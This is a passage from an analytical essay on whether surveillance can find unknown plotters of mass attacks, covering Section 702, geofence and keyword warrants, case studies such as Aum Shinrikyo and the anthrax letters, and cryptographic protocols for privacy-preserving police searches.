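The email that exposed Zazi came from a different programme, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the emails and calls of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. In July 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that Section 702 had been the "initial catalyst" in about 30 cases, identifying previously unknown plotters or plots, and had supported an existing investigation in about 20 others. The Board's rough count of arrests in these cases was well over a hundred. About 40 of the cases involved only people and plots abroad, which supports the objection that New America's list missed much of the NSA's work.

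The Board found that in the vast majority of these cases, surveillance seemed to have begun with a specific person whom the government had reason to connect with terrorism. It did not regard Section 702 as bulk collection, because analysts choose each target individually. Still, the NSA targeted 89,138 people under the programme in 2013. Many of them were not suspected terrorists, because the law also permits surveillance of people who merely have useful foreign intelligence.

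The Board thought ordinary court orders might have done the same job in some instances, but that the slower procedure would limit the number of targets and could mean missing important messages.

The Board judged the two programmes in the same year, largely from the same list of successes, and reached opposite conclusions about their value. That makes its praise for Section 702 more believable. Geoffrey Stone, a law professor who served on a separate White House review panel, described the contrast as "night and day".

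Later evidence is even more favourable, but harder to check. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found in 2023 that Section 702 remained highly valuable, and singled out searches that helped identify and warn the victims of foreign hackers. Its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff study, describes an ISIS-inspired plan to attack a large concert in Europe. Information from the programme helped police there identify, monitor and arrest the plotters before they could cause mass casualties. In another case, in 2023, the FBI stopped an American who had picked out specific infrastructure sites to attack. It had first identified him less than a month earlier, and searches of the stored messages helped agents follow him as he moved between communication platforms. By the time of the 2026 report, the programme was targeting about 350,000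 people a year.

Many of the 2026 examples came from short accounts that the intelligence agencies supplied. One, about plotters in the Middle East and Africa, appears almost word for word in the U.S. Intelligence Community's *FISA 702 Headlines* (2026), a leaflet promoting the programme. The Board also had only one member left after President Trump removed its three Democrats. Civil-liberties groups quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) said the study should not count as a report from an independent board.

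The examples may still be true, but agencies choose which successes to present, and outsiders can't see the investigations in which the same surveillance found nothing. Secrecy also makes weak claims hard to expose. In December 2013 a federal judge in New York upheld the phone-records programme, relying partly on the government's account of its value, and said that giving examples is dangerous because it reveals methods.

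### Why the British review was more favourable

In 2016 the British government asked David Anderson, then its independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, to examine four bulk powers in a bill before Parliament: intercepting communications, acquiring metadata from phone and internet companies, hacking equipment on a large scale, and holding large sets of personal data. In *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, Anderson (2016) found a proven operational case for all of them except bulk hacking, for which he thought the case was distinct but not yet proven. He described bulk interception as of "vital utility", according to *Report into bulk powers welcomed by government*, a legal news item from Your Expert Witness.

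Anderson and a small security-cleared team studied about 60 detailed cases from the three British intelligence agencies. They read internal documents in which the agencies discussed how useful the powers were, and asked some 85 officials, among other things, whether other methods could have achieved the same results. They concluded that alternatives were often slower, more dangerous, more expensive, less effective or more intrusive.

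Anderson did not dispute the American verdict on phone records, but he argued that it didn't apply to Britain because the nearest British power was so different. British agencies could collect location data and data about emails and texts as well as calls. They could run complex analyses of the data, whereas the NSA could only trace contacts. They also used the power far more. The NSA queried about 300 starting numbers in 2012, while MI5, the domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to use its bulk communications data in 2015. Anderson's 25 case studies of the power included live attack plans in Britain.

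Differences in terminology explain some of the rest. In one common form of British bulk interception, computers check traffic on a cable against specific addresses or numbers and keep the matches. Anderson considered this very similar to Section 702, which the American Board had praised but declined to call bulk. The British and American reviewers therefore approved of much the same technique under different names.

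The two reviews also applied different tests, so a power could easily pass Anderson's and fail the American Board's. The Board asked whether the unique value of the phone records outweighed the loss of privacy. Anderson assessed only the operational case, because his terms of reference left the weighing against privacy to Parliament. He also considered how the powers helped against espionage, cyberattacks, organised crime and child abuse, whereas the Board's remit was terrorism.

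Anderson's review is good evidence that British agencies would lose something useful without bulk powers. It is weaker evidence that these powers find plotters whom nobody suspects, and it doesn't estimate how often they do. The agencies selected the case studies, and even if all 60 were genuine successes, they wouldn't show how often the powers failed. A reviewer could estimate the success rate much better by drawing investigations at random from the agencies' files.

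### The value of old records

In 2015, a National Research Council committee studied the narrower question of whether software could let American agencies replace bulk collection with targeted collection. It concluded that no software could fully do so. The main reason, according to Space Daily's *Report says no technological replacement exists for bulk data collection* (2015), was that bulk collection preserves a record of the past. The committee also concluded that software could improve targeting and control how analysts use the data.

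If the police first hear of a suspect in June, targeted collection can begin only then. If the suspect stopped calling an accomplice in March, a store of everyone's records from the previous year will reveal the connection, but the new data won't. This could matter a great deal for detecting a team that spends months preparing a weapon and goes quiet near the end. According to the Associated Press' *Science panel* (2015), the committee warned that ending all bulk collection would mean losing some intelligence.

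The committee did not try to show that bulk collection had stopped any plots, and its argument is mostly about investigating known suspects rather than finding new ones. The government also does not have to store past records itself. When Congress ended the NSA's bulk phone-records programme in 2015, it left the records with the phone companies and let the agency query them there. James Comey, then the FBI's director, expected the new arrangement to work at least as well as the old one.

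### People who heard about the plan

Tips from the public are possible because many attackers tell somebody. Researchers call this leakage, and most of the recent work on it concerns mass shootings, which are much more common than attempts at larger attacks. *Four ways school shootings are averted* (Riedman) describes an analysis of 124 publicly reported cases from 2018 to 2023 in which someone planned a gun attack on a school, or tried to obtain weapons for one, but did not carry it out. In one recurring pattern, the suspects posted online, made threats in public or copied the look of earlier attackers, and their peers were usually the first to notice. In another, they confided in a friend, relative or colleague, who was crucial in alerting the authorities.

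Reading private messages would add nothing in the first pattern, since the signs were already public. It could help in the second if the confidant stayed silent. It is hard to say how often confidants do, and a list of averted attacks is a poor guide because it leaves out attackers whose friends knew and told nobody.

Leakage is also often vague. CNA's *Fame Seeking Fixation and Leakage* (2026), a brief from an American research organisation, reports that offenders who wanted fame or took inspiration from an earlier attacker were significantly more likely to leak in less explicit ways, such as through an obsession with past mass shooters. A classmate who knows the person may find this alarming, but software that saw only the messages would have to distinguish it from the common interest in true crime. CNA recommends training friends, relatives and teachers, as well as professionals, to recognise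 and act on such signs.

Better data on how plots end are becoming available. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) identified 74 violent attacks or plots with ties to extremism or online radicalisation, involving 92 people. The review relied on public reporting and ISD's own monitoring of extremists, so it probably misses plots that the authorities ended quietly. START, an American consortium of terrorism researchers, has classified 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes from 1990 to 2021 by whether they succeeded, failed or were foiled. The National Institute of Justice describes a similar project that used previously unreleased police records to study mass shootings. Comparing foiled plots with successful ones is the right approach, because a warning sign is of little use if it is just as common among attackers nobody stopped.

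It is uncertain how far this applies to catastrophic plans. Many school attackers are teenagers surrounded by people who see them every day. A team of five making a pathogen would have more members who might talk, but would probably also be more disciplined. A competent adult working alone might tell no one.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closer to a catastrophic attack than almost any other private group. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The cult had also tried several times since 1990 to spread biological agents, without any known casualties. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). They judged the biological programme a failure but thought the chemical programme was more capable than the attacks suggested.

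The police had reasons to investigate the cult more than five years before the subway attack. In November 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for families opposed to Aum, along with his wife and baby son. There was an Aum badge in the family's flat. A few months later one of the killers anonymously sent the police a map showing where the child was buried, but their search found nothing. In 1993 people living near the cult's Tokyo building complained of a stench. It came from an attempt to spread anthrax from the roof, but the cult had used a harmless strain.

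The signs then became more specific. In June 1994 sarin killed seven people in Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule on a land dispute involving Aum. The police focused on a local man who had reported the attack. That summer, people living near the cult's main compound complained of fumes. By the end of the year police chemists had found traces of sarin by-products in the soil there, and a national newspaper published the finding on 1 January 1995. Suppliers also had records of chemical purchases by the cult's front companies.

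Different organisations held these pieces of information. One prefectural police force was investigating the Sakamoto family's disappearance, another was investigating the Matsumoto attack, and a third was responsible for the area around the compound. Aum also had legal status as a religious organisation, which made officials reluctant to confront it. When the police finally planned large raids for March 1995, the cult found out and attacked the subway first.

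Reading everyone's private messages would probably have added little to the case for investigating Aum, which was already strong. Tapping its leaders' phones might have added a good deal, especially about the biological programme, whose purpose no outsider had recognised. But that would have been targeted surveillance of a group already linked to a family's disappearance, and Japan had no general wiretapping law until 1999. Phone taps would also have missed what members who lived and worked together said in person. Asahara, the cult's leader, discussed the subway attack with senior followers in the back of a limousine. A system for reading messages would have missed that conversation, though Bostrom's freedom tags would have recorded it.

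The newspaper story may have saved many lives. After it appeared, the cult destroyed most of its chemical stock and dismantled equipment, and the sarin it used on the subway was a small, impure batch made in a hurry.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The death toll was far below the catastrophic range, but the sender had a dangerous pathogen in a form that could have killed many more people.

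The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory in Maryland, had carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks alone. He had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. Investigators had earlier spent years on another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government eventually agreed to pay him a settlement worth $5.8 million.

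If Ivins was the sender, several people and institutions had warning signs before the attack. A counsellor who saw him in 2000 later said she had told the local police that he had described a plan to poison a young woman. Ivins had emailed a former colleague about his paranoia and delusional thoughts. The laboratory's entry records showed that he worked unusually long hours alone at night shortly before each set of letters. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records after his death and concluded that his long psychiatric history should have disqualified him from working with anthrax.

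A system for reading private messages would have supplied only one part of this evidence, his emails. The Justice Department published none in which he described the plan beforehand, so software searching for a plot might have found nothing to flag. Software searching for signs of paranoia would have flagged him along with a huge number of harmless people. The emails are alarming only in combination with his work with anthrax, which his employer already knew about. Checking the medical and entry records of the relatively few people who handled the bacterium could have singled him out without anyone reading the public's messages.

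## Can warrants reach a plotter nobody yet suspects?

Police who want to read someone's messages usually have to persuade a judge that they will find evidence of a crime. A careful plotter working alone may give them nothing to show the judge. Police forces and legislators have partly solved this problem with searches that start from a place, a phrase or a foreigner's email address and can lead to a name the police did not have. But most of these searches can be used only after a crime, so they are much better at finding attackers than plotters.

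### What an ordinary warrant requires

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches. It was a response to the general warrants of the eighteenth century, which let British officers search almost any house they chose. In a criminal investigation, officers now normally apply for a warrant to a magistrate who is independent of the police. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a US Supreme Court decision about phone-location records, restates the two tests for a warrant. The magistrate must find probable cause, meaning a "fair probability" that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and the warrant must say with "particularity" what the officers may search. For a federal wiretap, the police must also explain why ordinary methods have failed or would be unlikely to work, and the order lasts at most 30 days unless a judge renews it.

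A warrant doesn't have to name a suspect. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a search of a student newspaper for photographs of a violent demonstration. Nobody suspected the newspaper of a crime, but the Court held it was enough that the evidence was probably there. A technology company can be in the same position when it holds evidence of someone else's crime.

To tap someone inside the United States, intelligence agencies normally need an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), orders based on probable cause covered 606 targets in 2025, of whom 49 were Americans. The judges sometimes refuse requests. In January 2025 they turned down an FBI request to use a classified technique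 because the bureau had not shown that a foreign power or its agent was using each place or account it wanted to monitor.

Software could in principle supply the suspicion needed for a warrant, but only in some cases. The Supreme Court declines to put a number on probable cause, but "fair probability" can hardly mean the one in 10,000 chance that a flagged person was a plotter in the earlier worked example. A flagged contact of a known plotter could meet the standard, so the searches the law allows are roughly those most likely to find a plotter.

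Suppose a chemist works alone, tells nobody, and buys what he needs from suppliers he has used for years. If the police had his name and one good reason to suspect him, they could probably get a warrant for his laptop the same day, but it would be hard for them to identify him and find that reason.

### Starting from a place

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Judging by camera footage and witness accounts, he seemed to have been talking on a phone as he approached, but the police could not identify him. At the time, Google ran a service called Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were inside a given area at a given time. This one covered a 150-metre radius around the credit union.

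| Stage | Whose records | What the police saw |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches its database | More than 500 million users | Nothing |
| Step one | 19 users | Positions inside the circle during one hour, without names |
| Step two | 9 users | Positions anywhere during two hours, without names |
| Step three | 3 users | Names, email addresses and phone numbers |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right afterward.

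The magistrate approved this procedure once, at the start. After that, officers decided which users to include in the next step, and the warrant gave them almost no criteria. They first asked for the fuller data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted. Even without names, the second step showed people travelling to homes, a school and a hospital, which might be enough to identify some of them.

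Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

A tower dump is an older search of the same kind. A phone company gives the police the records of every phone that connected to a particular mast during a particular period. These records normally identify the phones from the start, but they locate them less precisely. In an earlier Supreme Court case, phone-company records placed the suspect only within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. In a city, a dump covering such an area may list thousands of people. Police therefore often compare dumps from several crime scenes to find a number that appears in more than one, which makes the method most useful against serial offenders.

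### Starting from a phrase

A keyword warrant orders a search-engine company to disclose who searched for a particular phrase. In 2016 a man abducted a woman from her home in Pennsylvania and raped her. The state police thought he might have looked her up beforehand, so they obtained a warrant for all searches of her name or address in the week before the attack, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvania Allows Warrantless Use of Google Searches on Person* (2025). TechSpot reports that someone had searched for the address twice, hours before the attack. This led the police to John Kurtz, who was convicted of that assault and others.

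Fortune (2026) reports that police have also used keyword warrants to investigate a series of bombings in Texas and a fatal arson in Colorado, and calls Google's data obviously valuable when there is no suspect.

In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the search, but without a majority opinion. Three of the seven justices thought that neither the Fourth Amendment nor the state constitution protects Google search terms. According to the law professor Kerr (2025) in *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?*, a fourth would have agreed if she had needed to decide the point. The leading opinion compared Google to a bank or a phone company. Under an older rule called the third-party doctrine, customers of such businesses give up their claim to privacy in the records they hand over.

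### What the Supreme Court decided in Chatrie

Six months later the US Supreme Court made that comparison much harder to defend. On 29 June 2026 it ruled six to three that the police had carried out a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. The majority rejected the government's argument that two hours of movements reveal too little to count as a search, saying that even a single trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer is private and that the Amendment has no grace period in any case. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his movements with Google, but the majority replied that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

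The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional, because no magistrate supervised them. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in a short record, centred on a public place, that he had chosen to share. The ruling probably won't help Chatrie, since courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant later found defective. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), nobody yet knows whether a valid geofence warrant is possible.

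A change Google made in July 2025 may have mattered more than the ruling. The company moved Location History from its own servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Apple, Uber and others had also received such warrants, but Google was the only company known to have responded to them. Police can still seek geofence warrants for data from other apps. The UNC School of Government gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice allows it to collect precise locations and sets no specific limit on how long it keeps them.

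The Court wrote only about location, but lawyers expect its reasoning to spread. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that the logic is not limited to location. Search terms are an obvious next case, and the view of the three Pennsylvania justices now looks vulnerable.

The Court also kept an exception for emergencies, so police who have good reason to think an attack is imminent may be able to run a geofence search without a warrant. This makes the law less of an obstacle to stopping an imminent catastrophe than one might expect, but the exception helps only police who already know that something is about to happen and roughly where to look.

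### Is a reverse search a general warrant?

Chatrie's lawyers compared the first step to a general warrant because the police had no suspect and Google had to search everybody's records to find the 19 that matched. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had accepted this argument in another case in 2024 and ruled out geofence warrants altogether. The digital-rights group EFF and two associations of defence lawyers argued similarly against the keyword warrant in Kurtz, which they said violated the privacy of countless innocent people.

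The government replied that it had asked for specific information and had probable cause to believe that Google held it, much as the police in 1978 had reason to think the newspaper held photographs. Defenders of these searches add that they affect many people briefly and identify very few. In this case, the police learned the names of three out of more than 500 million users.

As in the dispute over GCHQ, the critics are counting what software scanned and the defenders are counting what reached officials. The objection to scanning alone seems too broad, because it would also apply when a bank looks up one customer's account. The bank's software may pass over everyone else's, and nobody calls that a search of every customer. The complaint about the people who reached the later steps is stronger. The police had little reason to suspect most of them except that they had been near a credit union,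 and officers alone chose whose journeys to follow out of the circle. Requiring the police to return to a judge before each step would meet much of this complaint. It would take some time, but the delay matters little when the robbery is already over.

Cryptography can limit what each side learns from a search of location data, but it would not stop the police from drawing the circle somewhere else. The court's majority observed that two hours of location data could just as easily show who attended a gun show or a political rally. Somebody still has to decide which searches are acceptable.

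### Foreign targets under Section 702

Under Section 702, which produced the email that exposed Najibullah Zazi, no judge approves the individual targets. Instead, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court once a year to approve the topics they want intelligence on and the rules for collecting it. The court has so far approved four topics: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, the drug trade.

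To add a target, an analyst must then explain in writing why the user of a selector, such as an email address or phone number, is probably a foreigner abroad who has, or is likely to receive or send, intelligence on one of the approved topics. The analyst then enters the selector, and Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's choices afterwards. The standard for choosing targets is much looser than probable cause, which helps to explain why ODNI counted more than 500 times as many targets under Section 702 in 2025 as under individual orders.

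American companies supply the target's messages, including any exchanged with people in the United States, and the agencies store them. Officials can later search them for a particular American's name or number. To run such a search, the FBI needs a written justification and the approval of a supervisor or lawyer, but no warrant. It made 7,413 of these searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community.

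Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance has continued. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved the latest certifications on 17 March, and the Brennan Center, a research and advocacy group, says the lapse does not invalidate them, so collection can continue until they expire in March 2027. If Congress has not restored the power by then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to cover the gap.

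The main dispute over renewal is whether officials should need a warrant before searching the store for an American's messages. Supporters of the existing law want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that Congress would otherwise pass "a very different 702" (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden, who has long campaigned for a warrant requirement, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). By 18 November, negotiators had not agreed whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill.

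A warrant requirement for these searches would probably have made little difference in Zazi's case. The NSA found his email without searching for an American, and its contents would have given a judge ample reason to approve a search for his other messages. The requirement would hinder officials more when they have only a weak hint, or when they are looking for a foreign hacker's American victims, because the victims are not suspected of anything.

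Losing Section 702 altogether would matter more. The government could still have sought an individual order for a known al-Qaeda courier, since the law treats a terrorist group as a foreign power. It would struggle to get one for a foreigner who merely seemed likely to hear from terrorists, and it may discover some unknown plotters only because they write to someone like that.

### Europe's courts and Britain's double lock

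European judges have been more willing than American critics to accept bulk searches in principle. In Big Brother Watch (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that states may intercept communications in bulk, but only with "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the government must approve the operation at the outset, and officials must assess at each stage whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate. An independent body must also supervise the operation and be able to review it afterwards. National law must set out how analysts select messages and when they must delete them.

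The British system before the court failed in three ways. A minister approved the warrants without any independent check. Applications did not describe the categories of search terms that analysts would use. Analysts could use terms tied to a particular person, such as an email address, without first getting internal approval.

Britain had already changed its law by then. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, warrants need a "double lock": a minister decides whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve it. In urgent cases the minister can act alone, but a commissioner must review the decision within three working days. The commissioner reviews the minister's reasoning, as a court reviews a government decision, so the second lock is a weaker check than a fresh decision by a judge.

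Under the Act, a "thematic" warrant can cover a group of people who share a purpose or activity, and the police need to name or describe only as many of them as they reasonably can. Such a warrant could cover unidentified members of a cell, but only after the police had learned that the cell existed. For bulk interception, an analyst who wants to pick out the content of messages from someone known to be in Britain needs a separate targeted warrant. Britain therefore already has something close to the rule that American reformers want.

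The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter, mainly about metadata. In 2014 it struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records on all their customers for six months to two years. It later ruled that states may not order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight even serious crime. They may order retention for particular groups of people, or for places such as airports.

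The court made an exception for national security in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). A state facing a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" may order companies to keep everyone's records for a limited time, if a court or independent body can review the order. On similar terms, it may have software analyse everyone's traffic and location data for signs of terrorism, as French law already allowed. Of the legal powers described here, this analysis comes closest to a search for plotters nobody knows anything about, and it has all the difficulties of finding rare people by their patterns.

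The exception also fits catastrophic plans rather badly. The court wanted it to be temporary and said retention must not become systematic, but if a technology ever made mass killing easy, the threat would be permanent. Judges would then have to choose between renewing an emergency power indefinitely and giving it up while the danger remained.

### Which of these could find a plan in time

Geofence warrants and tower dumps require a place and a time, so before an attack they can help only if the preparations included an event that investigators can place and date, such as a theft from a laboratory, a test explosion or a smaller attack. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, released sarin in Matsumoto almost nine months before it attacked the Tokyo subway. Today, a list of the phones near the first release might lead investigators to the group in time to prevent the second attack. But a plotter can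 defeat both methods by leaving his phone at home.

Keyword searches look more promising because people often do research before they act, but to use them in advance, the police would have to guess a phrase that plotters search for and other people seldom do. Google held the evidence against Kurtz hours before he attacked, but no one knew which address to ask about. Very few people look up a particular private address in a given week, so anyone who does is worth investigating after a crime there. A search for a well-known nerve agent is much less revealing. If 200,000 people searched for it in a year and one of them was a plotter, each would have a one in 200,000 chance of being that plotter, which is far short of probable cause. A more technical phrase would produce a shorter list, but the police would have to know the plotter's method to choose it, and a careful plotter could stay off the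 list by using an anonymous connection or a library book.

Section 702 is the only American tool among these that regularly finds plotters before they act, because it lets agencies follow conversations as they happen, without waiting for a crime. It offers very little against the chemist in the earlier example, who has no foreign contacts and asks nobody for anything. Once a supplier, colleague or relative reported something odd, investigators could target him with a warrant, and an ordinary one would probably be enough.

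## Can records be searched without handing them over?

A tower dump gives the police thousands of people's records so that they can find one person. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s that the police don't need to see all those records, because several parties can compute an answer from their records without showing them to each other. Researchers have built versions of some useful police searches that work this way and run in minutes. These methods can make a search much less intrusive when investigators already have a lead, but they don't supply the lead, and they are still very slow at judging what a message means.

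### An answer without the inputs

Secure multiparty computation methods let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. Suppose three chemical suppliers want to know how much of a substance one customer has bought from them in total, but none will show its sales records to a competitor. They have sold him 40, 25 and 70 kilograms. Each supplier splits its figure into three random-looking shares that add up to it, ignoring the thousands. Supplier A, for example, splits 40 into 312, 905 and 823, which add up to 2,040. Each supplier keeps one share and sends one to each of the others. It then adds up the three shares it holds and announces the total.

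| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Adds up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's shares | 312 | 905 | 823 | 40 |
| B's shares | 611 | 77 | 337 | 25 |
| C's shares | 450 | 128 | 492 | 70 |
| Announced totals | 373 | 110 | 652 | 135 |

The suppliers learn that the customer bought 135 kilograms. B has seen only one of A's three shares, a random number from which B can't infer anything about A's sales. But if B and C tell each other their own sales, they can subtract them from 135 and work out that A sold 40. The method can't prevent this, because it reveals the total. The suppliers would learn less if they computed only whether the total exceeds 100 kilograms, which is possible but takes more steps than addition.

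Private set intersection is a special case in which the parties learn which entries their lists share and nothing else about each other's entries. A police force might want to know whether any of its 500 suspects is among a hotel chain's 20,000 guests, without showing the chain its suspects or seeing the other guests.

Two sides can't keep their phone numbers private by scrambling each one into a code with the same public formula and comparing the codes. There are only about ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so anyone with a computer can scramble them all and look up which number matches each code.

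A better method lets each side encrypt the entries with its own secret key, and the result is the same whichever key is used first. In a toy version, each side encrypts a number by raising it to a secret power, dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder. The police's secret power is 3 and the hotel's is 7. If both lists contain the number 5, the police encrypt their copy as 10, and the hotel then encrypts the 10 as 14. The hotel encrypts its own copy as 17, and the police then encrypt the 17 as 14. Both sides can see that the two entries match. If 23 is replaced with a number hundreds of digits long, neither side can feasibly work out the other's secret power, so the entries that don't match remain unreadable.

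### The High Country Bandits

A series of bank robberies prompted the best-known police version of this idea. According to HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?*, two men known as the High Country Bandits robbed 16 rural banks in Arizona and Colorado. A witness had seen one of them using a mobile phone, so the FBI obtained tower dumps for several of the robberies and looked for a phone that appeared in all of them. The dumps contained about 150,000 numbers. *Privacy in the Dumps* (Lux, 2020) reports four dumps and two matching phones, one for each robber, while the cryptographers who took up the case report three dumps and one matching phone.

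Either way, the search worked, and the FBI ended up with the numbers of nearly 150,000 people who had only been near a bank. Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, designed a way to get the robber's number without the others. Several government agencies have to take part, and each holds its own keys. The protocol uses two kinds of encryption. ElGamal encryption is randomised, so the same phone number looks different each time it is encrypted, and nobody can match entries by looking at them. Pohlig–Hellman encryption, which works like the toy example, always gives the same result for the same number and keys. The agencies can add and remove layers of either kind in any order.

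1. A repository holds the tower records, with every phone number under one ElGamal layer for each agency.
2. The agencies agree which lists to compare, and each creates a temporary Pohlig–Hellman key.
3. The first agency removes its ElGamal layer from every entry, adds a Pohlig–Hellman layer and passes the lists on. The other agencies do the same in turn.
4. When the last agency has finished, only the Pohlig–Hellman layers remain. Identical numbers now look identical, so the agencies can find the entries that appear in every list, although they still can't read them.
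5. The agencies count the matches. If there are too many, any one of them can delete its temporary key, and nobody can then read the results. Otherwise they remove the remaining layers from the matching entries only.

The fifth step lets a judge set limits in advance. HuffPost gives the example of three tower dumps that coincide with three Justin Bieber concerts. The search would match thousands of teenage fans, exceed the judge's cap and stop without identifying any of them.

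*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) reports that the original program took 116.2 minutes to process 150,000 entries on three computers. A version that handled many entries at once on better machines took 10.5 minutes. Either would have been fast enough for an investigation lasting days.

The number of innocent people who match depends mostly on the number of lists. Suppose a country has 100 million phones and each dump contains 50,000 of them, chosen at random. Two dumps would have about 25 phones in common by chance. With three dumps, the expected number falls to about 0.01, so a phone that appears in all three almost certainly belongs to someone with a reason to be there. Real travel is less random, and a lorry driver on a regular route could easily match. Still, this is a much better test than any of the detectors that look for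 plotters by their general behaviour, because the police know three places where the robber must have been.

Under the protocol, phone companies still have to record where everyone's phone is, and software still processes every entry. If all the agencies conspired, they could decrypt the whole repository, so Segal and colleagues suggest using three, one for each branch of government. American police may also get few chances to try the method, because a federal judge in Mississippi ruled in August 2026 that no tower-dump warrant can be constitutional (Arnold & Porter, *Signal Lost*, 2026).

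### Following a suspect's contacts

Investigators more often start from a suspect than from a set of places. They trace the suspect's contacts, then those people's contacts, and so on, which is called contact chaining. If everyone has 30 contacts, a three-step search reaches about 27,000 people.

*Privacy-Preserving Lawful Contact Chaining* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) describes a way to trace a suspect's contacts across several phone companies without handing over their records. The warrant specifies three things: the suspect's phone number, the number of steps to follow, and a limit on how many contacts a person may have before the search stops going through them. The contact limit prevents meaningless links through places like a popular pizzeria, where one call from the suspect would put everyone else who has called the shop two steps away from him.

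The agencies send the suspect's number, in encrypted form, to his phone company. The company looks up his contacts and encrypts each contact's number so that only the contact's own phone company can read it. The agencies pass these encrypted numbers on to the right companies, which look up the next set of contacts in the same way. When the search reaches a number, the company that serves it also gives the agencies a copy encrypted under all of the agencies' keys. At the end, the agencies hold a list of everyone within the permitted distance, but they can't read it unless they all cooperate.

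The agencies are then supposed to compare this list with another, such as a tower dump, a terrorist watch list or the contacts of a second suspect, and decrypt only the matches. If two unconnected suspects in a country of 100 million each had a list of 27,000 people, about seven people would be on both lists by chance. Detectives could check that many, but the number would be higher if the suspects lived in the same town.

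The researchers ran their tests on data from 1.6 million users of Pokec, a Slovak social network. They divided the users among four computers that stood in for phone companies, and three more computers stood in for the agencies. A search that returned 937 people took 6.86 seconds, and one that returned 27,338 took 109.55 seconds. The time grew in proportion to the number of people found, at about 197 a second. The cryptographic work depends on how many people the search reaches, not on how many customers the companies have, so the far larger size of real phone companies matters less than it might seem.

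Some information does leak. The agencies learn how many contacts each unnamed person has and how far that person is from the suspect. In the basic version they also learn each person's phone company, though Segal and colleagues describe a slower variant that hides this. Each phone company learns whom the warrant targets and which of its own customers the search reached. The researchers consider this a useful check on the agencies, but an intelligence service would probably consider it a serious security problem, because a company employee could warn the suspect. The researchers suggest a modification that would hide from the companies which customers the agencies are looking at.

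The guarantees also assume that everyone is "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the steps correctly but try to learn what they can from the data they see. A rogue agent who altered the phone companies' data could make an innocent person appear in the results. The researchers thought cryptographic proofs of correct behaviour might prevent this, but had not built them.

### Protecting bystanders with noise

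Hiding the inputs doesn't limit what people can infer from the result. If the police arrest someone after a contact search, his friends may guess that one of them led the police to him. Differential privacy limits these inferences by adding random noise, so that changing any one person's data would barely change the probability of any published result.

Suppose that a randomised procedure M runs on a database D, and that D′ is the same database with one person's data changed. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every set S of possible results,

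Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 11 per cent more likely. If ε is 1, it can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely. The ε values of separate results add up, so twenty results at 0.1 each can have a combined ε of 2, which raises the limit to more than seven times as likely.

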